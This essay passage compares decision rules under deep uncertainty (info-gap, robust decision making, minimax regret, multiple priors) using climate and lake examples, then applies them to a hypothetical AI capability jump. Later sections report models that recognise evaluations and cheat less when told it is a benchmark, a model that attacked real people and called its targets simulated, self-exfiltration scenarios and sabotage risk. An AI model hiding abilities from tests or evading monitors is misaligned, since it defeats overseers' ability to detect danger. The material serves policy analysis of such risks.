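Finding out how much error a decision can tolerate is the simplest part of info-gap theory and the most useful. For captive breeding, if every credible estimate of the chance of success is above 44%, nobody has to settle on one, as with the break-even probability of a dry Colorado River. A manager who thinks the chance could be 30% should find out more before capturing any animals, and knows which estimate to improve first. This check doesn't require the rest of the theory, and Maguire and colleagues had already done much the same with their sensitivity test.

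The full robustness calculation is useful when many estimates could be wrong together. Changing one estimate at a time would not have shown how quickly the result for captive breeding worsens when its chances of survival fall and the probabilities shift at the same time. Analysts should repeat the calculation from several very different starting estimates, as Sniedovich recommends. The 1987 and 2005 figures are two such starting points. Captive breeding is the most robust option from both if the manager requires at least a 7.1% chance of survival, and that agreement is more reassuring than a high robustness score from either one alone.

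The method also works better when the minimum acceptable result is set by something outside the analysis, such as a legal safety limit or a fixed budget. If the analyst chooses the minimum, the choice can determine the answer. In the rhino example, a minimum of 6% favours the reserve and a minimum of 8% favours captive breeding, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either figure.

Sometimes a fixed requirement makes an unknown probability irrelevant. McCarthy describes a manager who is searching a site for an invasive plant. Removing the plant takes 3 hours of work if the search finds it, and dealing with its spread takes 10 hours if the search misses it. Suppose the manager has 6 hours in total. The best plan is to search for 3 hours, which leaves just enough time to remove the plant. A shorter search is more likely to miss the plant, and a longer one leaves too little time to remove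 it. The best plan is the same whether the plant is probably there or probably not.

But the budget has to be a real limit, meaning that managers don't care how much of it they use as long as they stay within it. McCarthy doubts that many managers think this way. A manager who would rather spend 1 hour than 6 still needs to know how likely the plant is to be there.

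## Studies that gave one problem to several methods

The two rhino studies used different figures as well as different methods, so they can't show how much the method alone matters. A better test applies several methods to the same problem and figures. A few published studies, mostly on climate policy and water, come close to this.

### RDM and info-gap theory on climate policy

*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) applied RDM and info-gap theory to the same choice between greenhouse gas emissions paths. In the model, the climate's response was uncertain and might include an abrupt change past a threshold, but governments could learn about it over time. The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations.

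Hall and colleagues say the methods differ in how they order the analysis, treat losses and gains, and handle imprecise probabilities. Info-gap theory starts from a best estimate, while RDM starts from the full set of futures.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), Sniedovich examined a draft of the study, which compared four strategies in 2,662 futures. The draft said that neither method strictly ranks the options and that both only summarise trade-offs. Two methods can agree more easily if neither has to identify a best option. Sniedovich also objected that Ben-Haim's own books do tell users to choose the most robust option.

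The draft did not include each strategy's result in each future, although all 10,648 results (four strategies in 2,662 futures) would have fit in a spreadsheet. With those results, readers could have counted the futures in which each strategy worked to check whether info-gap theory's focus on the best estimate had distorted the ranking.

### Attitudes to loss

McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, isolated one possible cause of disagreement. They used DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy, and added a threshold at which an Atlantic ocean current shuts down. They tried eleven values each for the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, the trend in carbon intensity and the damage from a shutdown. The current was either sensitive to warming or not, which made 2,662 equally likely futures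 in total.

They then scored each emissions policy by

β × (average result in all futures) + (1 − β) × (average result in the worst 1%),

where β is the decision-maker's confidence in the probabilities. With β at 1, this is ordinary expected value, and the best policy cuts emissions by about 15% in 2015 and 40% in 2100. With β at 0, only the worst 1% of futures count, and the cuts rise from just over 20% to about 80%. The futures and their probabilities are the same in both cases, so the whole gap comes from the attitude to loss.

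The rule can be more cautious than a value of β between 0 and 1 suggests. At β = 0.8, each future in the worst 1% has 26 times the weight of any other future, and together they have about 21% of the total weight. A decision-maker who uses this rule acts much like someone who maximises expected value but thinks the worst 1% of futures are 21 times as probable as they are.

McInerney and colleagues also asked what would happen if governments learned in 2075 whether the current was sensitive to warming. The news hardly changed the policy that maximised expected value, because the risk to the current had little effect on that policy to begin with. It also hardly changed the policy that guarded only against the worst cases, which kept cutting emissions because the climate might still be very sensitive to carbon dioxide. Only the intermediate policy changed noticeably, with larger cuts if the current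 was sensitive and smaller ones if it wasn't. So a cautious rule doesn't always make new evidence more useful.

### A lake with an unknown threshold

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared expected utility, the precautionary principle and three versions of robust decision making. In their example, a town wants economic development, which adds phosphorus to its lake. The lake turns cloudy, perhaps permanently, if the phosphorus rises above some unknown concentration.

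Lempert and Collins used three versions of a robust approach. The first gives up some performance to depend less on assumptions, the second looks for results that are good enough in many futures, and the third keeps options open. All three identified similar strategies. Lempert and Collins concluded that a robust strategy may be better than the one with the highest expected utility if the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options.

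ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a course exercise, rebuilds the model. It could not fully reproduce the original results and had to read one strategy off a graph, so its figures are only approximate. Each year the lake keeps 20% of its phosphorus and receives an average of 0.1 units from nature and L units from the town. A clear lake therefore settles at a concentration of

X = (0.1 + L) / 0.8.

In a cloudy lake, phosphorus already in the system adds another 0.25 units a year. If the town stops polluting, the lake's phosphorus level settles at 0.35/0.8, or about 0.44. If the threshold is 0.9, the lake clears again, but if the threshold is 0.3, it stays cloudy.

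The town's scientists think the threshold is probably near 0.8 but could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. On their estimate, a permissive strategy that starts with 0.31 units of pollution a year has the highest expected utility. A cautious strategy starts with 0.01 units and increases slowly. The table gives the results for these two strategies and for a complete ban, which gains nothing but almost certainly keeps the lake clear.

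| Strategy | Result if the threshold is 0.3 | Result if it is 0.9 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | −311 | 15 | 311 |
| Cautious | −17 | 7 | 17 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 15 |

If these are the only two possible thresholds, the permissive strategy has the highest expected value when the probability of the low one is below about 3%. The cautious strategy is best between about 3% and 29%, and the ban is best above that. The scientists' distribution gives a threshold below 0.4 a probability of only about 0.2%, so the dispute between expected utility and the robust rules is mostly about whether to trust that figure. A town that suspects its scientists could be badly wrong can also reject the permissive strategy on expected value.

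Maximin selects the ban. Minimax regret also selects it, but by only 2 units, so a slightly better cautious strategy would change that result. This supports Lempert and Collins' condition that there should be enough options. With only the permissive strategy and the ban to choose from, the town would have to accept a large risk or give up all development.

People in a real town would also disagree about its goals. In *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, Singh, Reed and Keller (2015) studied a similar problem in which several decision-makers may not be able to agree on a single objective.

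### Minimax regret across 100 climate models

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, compared emissions policies across 100 climate-economy model structures. These were all the combinations of five projections of population, income and emissions, two climate models, two assumptions about when carbon removal becomes available, and five estimates of the damage from warming.

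They calculated the best emissions policy for each structure, then tested all 100 policies in all 100 structures. The policy with the smallest maximum regret reaches zero emissions in 2050. About 80% of the candidates reach zero later, and 30% only after 2100. Under the chosen policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C and ranges from 1.8°C to 2.6°C. Across all combinations of policy and structure, peak warming reaches as much as 5°C.

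Rennels and colleagues also calculated an expected-value policy, which maximises average welfare when every model structure is given equal probability. This policy reaches zero emissions almost 30 years later than the regret-based one. They conclude that aversion to regret leads to faster emissions cuts than averaging the models.

But another of their results undermines that conclusion. They also looked for the candidate with the lowest *average* regret, and it too reaches zero emissions in 2050. For any policy,

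average regret = average of the best possible results − average result of the policy.

The first term is the same for every policy, so the candidate with the lowest average regret also has the highest average welfare, which makes it the expected-value choice from the list of 100. The policy that reaches zero almost 30 years later maximises the same average, but it wasn't on the list. It was chosen from all possible paths, while the regret rules were limited to paths that were each ideal for one structure.

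A small example shows how the list alone can produce such a gap:

| Policy | Mild climate | Severe climate | Average result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast cuts | 90 | 100 | 95 | 10 |
| Medium cuts | 98 | 94 | 96 | 6 |
| Slow cuts | 100 | 20 | 60 | 80 |

The fast and slow policies are each ideal for one climate. If they are the only options, both expected value and minimax regret select fast cuts. If medium cuts are also an option, both rules select them. Someone who included medium cuts only when applying the expected-value rule would wrongly conclude that minimax regret is more cautious.

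So the study doesn't show that attitudes to regret explain the 30 years. Applied to the same list, the two rules gave nearly identical paths until 2050. After that, net carbon dioxide emissions quickly fell below zero under the minimax regret policy, but took several decades to do so under the other. A fair test would also use minimax regret to design a path.

The study gives better evidence on why both rules favour fast cuts. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon caused four times as much regret on average as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little, and up to fifteen times as much in the worst cases. Most of the highest regrets came from the one damage estimate in which warming permanently slows economic growth.

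Applied over three centuries, that estimate made some cold countries thousands of times richer with warming than without it, so Rennels and colleagues capped the benefit at 500% of national income. Judgments like this can greatly affect minimax regret, because the extreme scenarios decide the result, as they did for Britain's electricity.

All 100 policies were also fixed from the start. Marangoni et al. (2021) studied policies that respond to observed warming. These greatly reduced high regrets, both from overspending if the climate proved less sensitive and from excessive warming if it proved more sensitive.

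### Choices made before the rule

The list of policies is one of several choices that analysts make before they apply any decision rule. Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015), in *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, classify the methods by how analysts generate plans, sample the futures, measure robustness and identify the uncertainties that matter most. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, argues that methods such as RDM, many of which have no clear decision rule, contribute mainly to these earlier choices.

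The choice of which futures to include can affect the recommended policy more than the choice of decision rule. In the study by McInerney and colleagues, adding the ocean threshold and the uncertainty raised the expected-value policy's cuts by only a few percentage points by 2100. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai 2025) describes a study in which including five interacting climate tipping points, among them ice sheet loss and Amazon rainforest dieback, raised the initial social cost of carbon (the estimated damage from an extra tonne of emissions) nearly eightfold. That study also used explicit probabilities, so a method based on probabilities can also lead to a recommendation for strong action.

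The result also depends on the starting estimate. In a 1994 version of DICE, the same ocean threshold had justified larger emissions cuts. The 2007 version predicted lower concentrations of carbon dioxide, so with the best estimates the model never crossed the threshold, and including the threshold changed nothing.

Changing the requirement for success can reverse the choice of strategy. In the lake exercise, a regret of up to 12 units is acceptable, a limit taken from Lempert and Collins. If only the two original strategies are available, the cautious one meets that limit at all seven thresholds tested, while the permissive one fails at the lowest three. But if the town needed a gain of at least 10 units to keep its school open, it would have to take more risk, because the cautious strategy gains only about 7 even at a threshold of 0.9.

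*Risk, robustness and water resources planning under uncertainty*, a study of London's water supply, treats the required level of robustness as an explicit choice. It measures risk as the expected annual cost of restrictions on water use, and robustness as the ability to keep that risk tolerable under a wide range of conditions. Planners can use both measures together to see how much more they would have to invest for each increase in robustness.

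### Bayes' rule with several priors

Heal and Millner (2015) recommend a middle position for climate policy. They would keep several probability distributions, which may differ in quality, instead of merging them into one. Each distribution can still be updated by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. The difficulty is deciding what to do when the distributions support different actions.

Suppose three experts disagree about the probability that the lake's threshold is 0.3 rather than 0.9. The table shows the expected result of each strategy under each expert's estimate.

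| | First expert | Second expert | Third expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the low threshold | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| Permissive strategy | 12 | −17 | −115 |
| Cautious strategy | 7 | 5 | −3 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each expert favours a different strategy. There are several ways to proceed:

- **Unanimity.** Reject a strategy only if every expert prefers the same alternative to it. Here this rejects nothing.
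- **The worst expected result.** Choose the strategy that does best on its least favourable estimate. This selects the ban.
- **The largest expected regret.** For each expert, compare every strategy with that expert's favourite. The cautious strategy falls short by at most 5 units, the ban by 12 and the permissive strategy by 115, so this rule selects the cautious strategy.
- **Averaging.** Equal weights give a probability of 17%, and the cautious strategy has the highest expected value. But this merges the estimates, which Heal and Millner want to avoid.

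Suppose a water test gives a result five times as likely if the threshold is low. The three probabilities rise to about 5%, 36% and 77%. The experts still disagree widely, but all of them now prefer the cautious strategy to the permissive one, so even the unanimity rule rules out the permissive strategy. The largest expected regret is 12 for the cautious strategy and 6 for the ban, so the regret rule now selects the ban.

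The main attraction of using several priors is that the decision responds to evidence, and the experts can agree on what to rule out without first agreeing on a probability. But someone still has to decide whose priors to include, and under the worst-result rule a single very pessimistic expert can determine the decision. If officials try to avoid that choice by including every prior from 0% to 100%, the evidence can't narrow the range, because Bayes' rule leaves 0% and 100% unchanged and barely moves priors that are close enough to them.

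### Limits of the comparisons

All these results come from simulations. Nobody has had one group of towns use RDM and another use info-gap theory, then compared how many of their lakes turned cloudy. Each method also defines success differently, so a strategy chosen for low regret will naturally look good when scored on regret.

The studies cover few kinds of problem. Along with climate and the lake, they cover London's water supply, on which Matrosov, Woods and Harou (2013) compared RDM with info-gap theory. All of these problems have working simulation models, but there may be none for advanced AI.

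The papers are also not fully independent of one another. Lempert, one of the developers of RDM, co-wrote the 2007 lake study and both climate studies of 2012. Keller co-wrote the same two climate studies, the later ecosystem study and the 2026 study of 100 model structures. Hall had already published on info-gap theory with Ben-Haim, so the comparison by Hall and colleagues at least included advocates of both RDM and info-gap theory. These co-authors could still all have overlooked the same problems, and two studies that use versions of DICE can share its errors.

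Finally, the problems in these studies played out over decades. McInerney and colleagues let governments wait until 2075 for an answer about the ocean current, and the lake simulation runs for a century. After an AI incident, officials may have only a few days. A more relevant experiment would give teams the early evidence from past incidents, hide the outcomes and set a deadline of two days. Each team would use a different method, and the organisers would score all the decisions by the same losses, set in advance. The cases would have to include many false alarms, or the most cautious method would automatically score best.

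## The four methods applied to one AI incident

Suppose an AI company tells a regulator that its unreleased model has taken over a simulated corporate network, which none of its earlier models could do. No outsider has repeated the test, and the company can't rule out that a solution leaked into the training data. The regulator can let development continue, pause it for two weeks while independent testers examine the model, or halt it for many months.

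There are three possible states. In the first, there was no jump, and the result comes from a flaw in the test. In the second, there was a moderate advance, a real improvement that existing safeguards can mostly handle. In the third, there was a capability jump. All figures below are invented, and losses are in arbitrary units.

| | No jump | Moderate advance | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from carrying on | 0 | 10 | 100 |
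| Loss from a two-week pause with tests | 2 | 4 | 35 |
| Loss from a long halt | 30 | 25 | 10 |
| Prior probability | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Chance of such a report in this state | 10% | 20% | 50% |

The pause still loses 35 units if the jump is real, because the testers may miss it.

### Expected loss

Multiplying each prior by the chance of the report gives 0.090, 0.016 and 0.010, which add up to 0.116. Dividing each by that total gives posteriors of 77.6% for no jump, 13.8% for a moderate advance and 8.6% for a jump. The expected losses are:

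| Option | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 2.80 | 10.0 |
| Pause | 2.82 | 5.1 |
| Long halt | 29.2 | 27.6 |

Before the report, carrying on was slightly better than the other options. After it, the pause is clearly better, with about half the expected loss of carrying on. The halt is much worse than the pause. Even if a jump were certain to produce such a report, the report would raise the probability of a jump only to 16%, and the halt would still have an expected loss of 26 units, compared with 7.5 for the pause.

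The regulator may not trust the bottom row of the first table. If the report is worthless as evidence, the priors don't change, and pausing loses 0.02 units more than carrying on. If the report is as informative as the table assumes, carrying on loses 4.9 units more than pausing. A regulator who can't tell which is true therefore risks very little by pausing.

The midpoint rule for warnings of unknown reliability also makes the pause the best choice. It puts the chance of a jump at 5.3%, halfway between the prior and the posterior, which gives the pause an expected loss of 4.0, against 6.4 for carrying on. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) finds that, with a large number of signals, someone who minimises regret in this way reacts less than a Bayesian who knew the quality of the evidence.

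### Regret and worst cases

The lowest possible losses in the three states are 0, 4 and 10. Subtracting them gives the regrets.

| Option | No jump | Moderate advance | Jump | Largest regret | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 6 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| Pause | 2 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 35 |
| Long halt | 30 | 21 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Minimax regret selects the pause, and maximin selects the halt. Both margins are only 5 units, so modest changes to the losses could reverse either choice.

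A bigger problem is that neither result uses the report. The table of regrets was the same the day before the report arrived, so minimax regret would have selected a pause then too, and it would select another after two weeks of reassuring tests. Applied this way, the rule gives no basis for deciding when to start or end a pause.

Using several priors lets the evidence affect the decision again. Suppose that experts' priors for a jump range from 0.5% to 10%, and that they agree on the 8% prior for a moderate advance and on how likely the report was in each state. Before the report, the most sceptical expert preferred to carry on and the most worried one preferred to pause. After it, their probabilities for a jump are still far apart, at about 2% and 34%, but pausing has the lowest expected loss for both, so a regulator could act on that without deciding who is right.

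### How much error each option tolerates

For an info-gap analysis, let the 8.6% probability of a jump be wrong by up to a fraction *h* of itself, with an equal and opposite change in the probability of no jump. Suppose the regulator will accept an expected loss of at most 12. In the worst case within *h*, the expected losses are

carry on: 10.0 + 8.62*h*, and pause: 5.12 + 2.84*h*.

Carrying on stays within the limit up to an *h* of 0.23, or a jump probability of about 11%. The pause stays within it up to an *h* of about 2.4, or a probability of 29%. The halt exceeds the limit even on the best estimate, with an expected loss of 27.6.

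The limit of 12 is arbitrary, but the exact choice hardly matters here because the pause ranks first for any limit from 5.1 to about 29. The halt's expected loss is about 29 when a jump is ruled out and falls as a jump becomes more likely, so with any higher limit, the halt stays within the limit however wrong the estimated probability of a jump is.

It is less clear whether a tolerance of 2.4 is large enough. The most worried expert puts the probability of a jump at 34%, and at that probability the pause's expected loss is about 13, which is above the limit. An official who takes that expert seriously can't call the pause safe on this measure, although it is still the best of the three options.

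### Varying the quality of the tests

So far the pause's loss in a jump has been fixed at 35. In a robust decision making (RDM) study, analysts would vary it, because nobody knows how well the tests work. Call it *x*, and let *d* be the chance that the tests detect a real jump. If they do, the regulator turns the pause into a long halt and loses 12 units, 10 for the halt and 2 for the two weeks. If they don't, development resumes and the loss is 102. So

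*x* = 12*d* + 102(1 − *d*) = 102 − 90*d*,

and a loss of 35 means that the tests detect about 74% of jumps. The next table gives the point at which each rule abandons the pause.

| Rule | Selects the pause if *x* is below | Detection rate needed | Choice if the tests are worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 30 | 80% | Halt |
| Minimax regret | 40 | 69% | Halt |
| Expected loss | 92 | 12% | Carry on |
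| Info-gap, with a limit of 12 | 94 | 9% | Carry on |

If the tests detect more than 80% of jumps, every rule selects the pause. If they detect between 12% and 69%, expected loss and info-gap theory favour the pause, while minimax regret and maximin favour the halt. If they detect less than 9%, no rule selects the pause, but the rules favour opposite responses.

This explains a common dispute in which one official says the danger is too great to take chances and another says the probability is too low to justify a shutdown. They may disagree about values, but good enough tests would lead both to the same decision. Test quality is also easier to investigate than the probability of a jump or the right attitude to risk.

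The loss of 2 units when there was no jump assumes that the tests never raise a false alarm and cause a needless halt. If they do so in a fraction *f* of cases without a jump, the loss is 2 + 30*f*. At a detection rate of 74%, the pause has a higher expected loss than carrying on if *f* exceeds about 21%. A detection rate is therefore of little use without the false alarm rate, as with the small models that flagged sound code.

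An RDM study would vary the probabilities as well. It could test 25 futures by combining *x* values of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 with jump probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%, while keeping the probability of a moderate advance at 13.8%. The pause fails in a future if another option's expected loss is at least 5 units lower. This happens in six futures, and the halt is the better option in all six. The condition "a jump is at least 40% likely and *x* is at least 40" describes all six, along with two futures in which the pause works, so its coverage is 100% (6 of 6) and its density is 75% (6 of 8).

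The pause is a serious mistake when the tests are poor and the probability of a jump is high. Poor tests alone don't make it one, because the pause is never more than 2 units worse than carrying on. This suggests that the regulator should move to a halt if further evidence during the two weeks raises the probability of a jump above 40% while the testers still doubt that they would detect one.

### Models that recognise tests

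There are good reasons to doubt current tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch an AI system's misbehaviour are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. According to ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of runs of one pre-release test Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

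A model can consider whether it is in a test without behaving differently there. A difference between its behaviour in tests and in real use would lower *d*, but there is much less evidence about that. Anthropic had an investigator review transcripts of its audits, using tools for reading a model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, awareness of the test seemed to shape a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The objection is fair, because a regulator can't work out *d* without such an estimate.

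A small experiment gives some idea of how large the effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took a couple of days and used one environment. The experiment also measured cheating rather than ability.

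Suppose anyway that a model's awareness of being tested reduced detection of jumps in the same proportion. The detection rate would fall from 74% to about 15%, and *x* would rise from 35 to 88. The pause would still have the lowest expected loss, at 9.7 against 10.0 for carrying on. Minimax regret would select the halt by a wide margin.

A clean result would also be much weaker evidence if the tests had only a 15% chance of detecting a jump. After two weeks in which good tests find nothing, the probability of a jump falls from 8.6% to 2.4%, close to where it started. With the weaker tests, it falls only to 7.4%. The regulator would have learned almost nothing in those two weeks and would find it hard to justify lifting the pause based on the test results.

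Testers can partly compensate by doing more runs. If a model shows a behaviour in 34% of runs, ten runs have a 98% chance of catching it. At 7%, ten runs have only a 52% chance, and reaching 98% takes about 57 runs. But this works only if the model has an independent chance of showing the behaviour in each run. If it recognises every test and always hides the ability, more runs won't reveal it.

Bad behaviour in a test is better evidence than good behaviour, though companies can be tempted to explain it away by saying that the model thought nothing was real. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that in reconstructions of that test the model often decided for unsound reasons that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations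 where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An official estimating how likely an incident would be if there were no real danger should therefore be slow to accept the excuse that the model thought its targets were simulated.

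### How long the tests should last

Anthropic has adopted a waiting period as long as the pause in the example. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make future models more capable. The wait is meant as a first step towards a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI, one of five principles for legislation in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, writes that the inadequacy of 14 days "very nearly makes me speechless".

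In the example, if each extra week of a pause adds 1 unit of loss in every state, extending the pause from 14 days to 60 adds about 6.6 units. At an 8.6% probability of a jump, each percentage-point increase in the detection rate reduces expected loss by about 0.08 units. To offset the added loss, the extra weeks would have to raise the detection rate by 85 percentage points, which is impossible if the tests already detect 74% of jumps.

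But Anthropic's wait stops only one use of the model, so a week of it should lose far less than a week of a full pause. If it lost a tenth as much, 8.5 extra percentage points would be enough. Anyone arguing for a longer wait therefore has to explain what testers would find in the seventh week that they couldn't find in the second. Häggström's larger objection is that the whole race towards self-improving AI should stop, which calculating the length of a wait doesn't address.

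### Safety thresholds as triggers

Several AI companies already have their own triggers. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), before it had established that the model needed them. The protections included filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. One control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model, so copying it would take a thief a long time.

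Anthropic applied the safeguards because it was unsure whether Opus 4 had reached the capability threshold. Under its policy at the time, the company had to apply the higher standard if a model reached a threshold, or if it had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. It could remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

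Worse tests affect this kind of trigger very differently from an expected-loss calculation. As tests get worse, the calculation eventually favors continuing again, because a pause achieves little without good tests. Under Anthropic's rule, worse tests make it harder to rule out the danger, so the safeguards stay on. That makes sense for safeguards, which can stop some misuse even if nobody has detected the dangerous capability.

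Adding a fourth option to the example shows the advantage. Suppose continuing with stronger safeguards loses 3, 5 and 50 units in the three states. Its expected loss after the report is 7.3, worse than the 5.1 for a pause with good tests. But the 7.3 doesn't depend on the tests, so if their detection rate falls below about 46%, continuing with safeguards has a lower expected loss than pausing. Minimax regret still selects the halt, because safeguards leave a regret of 40 if the jump is real.

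This option is available only to a company that started building its safeguards before the incident. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun work on them around its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not need them.

If no test can rule out the danger, a rule triggered by doubt applies to every new model and no longer helps distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. Anthropic had a similar problem with another threshold, for AI that can do AI research. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than the company would like. So it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' or developers' work, as it had committed to do for all clearly more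 capable models.

Two weeks later the company rewrote the whole policy. The new version relies more on published safety goals and on regular reports that estimate the risk from all the company's models. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, welcomes the extra transparency but points out that it still rests largely on self-reporting. On balance, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, is harsher. It argues that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on for important decisions, and that the new policy is designed around flexibility.

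Both points have merit, and the second is more serious for a regulator. The policy went through at least nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, up to version 3.4. Some changes were minor clarifications, such as an April 2026 statement that the company is free to pause development whenever it sees fit. But that also leaves the company free not to pause. A trigger is supposed to settle the response before anyone knows how burdensome it will be, and it can't do that reliably if the company that bears the burden can also rewrite the trigger.

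### Proposals to use these methods for AI

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends robust decision making for advanced AI. Mengesha argues that companies' policies concentrate on preventing harm and give little guidance on what everyone should do when prevention fails. The existing triggers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are clear, but each works inside one company and covers one type of hazard. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but fails to improve itself, which leaves everyone unsure how dangerous the situation is.

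The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write the scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Companies could post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when the conditions in their plan were met.

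Mengesha also cites experiments in which groups had to pay jointly to avoid crossing a dangerous climate threshold. When players didn't know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted it to succeed. Each player had less reason to expect the others to pay. Published plans could help with that part of the problem, because a company is more likely to pause if it knows its competitors have committed to pausing on the same evidence.

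The registry resembles RDM more in its aim than in its method. It would collect plans and expose their weak points, but someone would still have to simulate the scenarios, and there is no trusted model of advanced AI to do that with. Mengesha accepts that badly set triggers can produce false alarms, which destroy credibility, or missed alarms, which let damage build up. A registry doesn't fix that by itself, because two dozen well-coordinated plans would still fail together if they all depended on the same unreliable test.

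*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) applies the Bayesian method to a different decision, how much weight an organisation should give to an AI system's advice. The organisation combines the AI's recommendation with one from a process it already trusts. As results come in, it updates its beliefs and adjusts the weight, taking into account what it may learn later. It doesn't treat the AI's stated confidence as a reason to trust it, which is a sensible principle for safety tests too.

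Dixon compared this policy with five simpler ones that used the same Bayesian beliefs, such as a fixed weight or a confidence threshold. When the AI was persistently poor, a simple policy that quickly fell back on the trusted process did best. The Bayesian policy scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or good. But it was built to maximise that same score, which gave it an advantage, and the tests used synthetic data and data from past financial markets. A regulator can learn little from them about rare incidents, where there may be one observation and no trusted process to fall back on.

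Dixon's setting shows that the three-option example is simplified. A pause is the first of two decisions, because the regulator chooses again when the test results come in, but the example represents that second decision with a single number, *x*. A fuller analysis would list each possible test result and the response to it, and working that out before an incident is most of what a regulator can usefully do.

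### What a regulator and a company could prepare

A regulator could agree on the table of losses in advance, when no particular company stands to gain or lose from it. The figures will be rough, but it is much easier to debate whether a needless halt means a loss of 30 units or 60 before there is a model to halt. The regulator could also arrange access, computing power and contracts for independent testers.

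Two weeks is too short to build a secure test environment from scratch. After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and named three changes it would make before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring while the tests run, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its work. These were good conditions for ending a pause because other people could check them. But if an incident had happened in September, an important government tester would have been partly out of action, so a regulator needs a second team it can call.

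The regulator should also decide in advance what to do if the testers report after two weeks that they can't tell. Expected loss and minimax regret give opposite advice in that case in the example, and officials who have never discussed it will improvise. A reasonable default would be to require stronger safeguards while the doubt lasts, with a halt if the probability of a jump has risen above a stated level.

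A company can supply numbers nobody else has, from its older models' test results and its log of harmless alerts. It could also have safeguards ready to switch on, as Anthropic did, and work out what a week's pause would cost at each stage of training.

Most usefully, the company could measure the detection rate by training copies of a model to hide an ability, mixing them with ordinary copies, and asking testers who don't know which is which to find them. If the testers found 15 of 20, the rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91%. A model that learned to hide an ability by itself might be harder to catch. The result would settle the choice for an official who minimises expected loss, because that official needs a rate of only 12%. An official who minimises the largest regret needs 69%, which is inside the interval, and would have to ask for a bigger trial.
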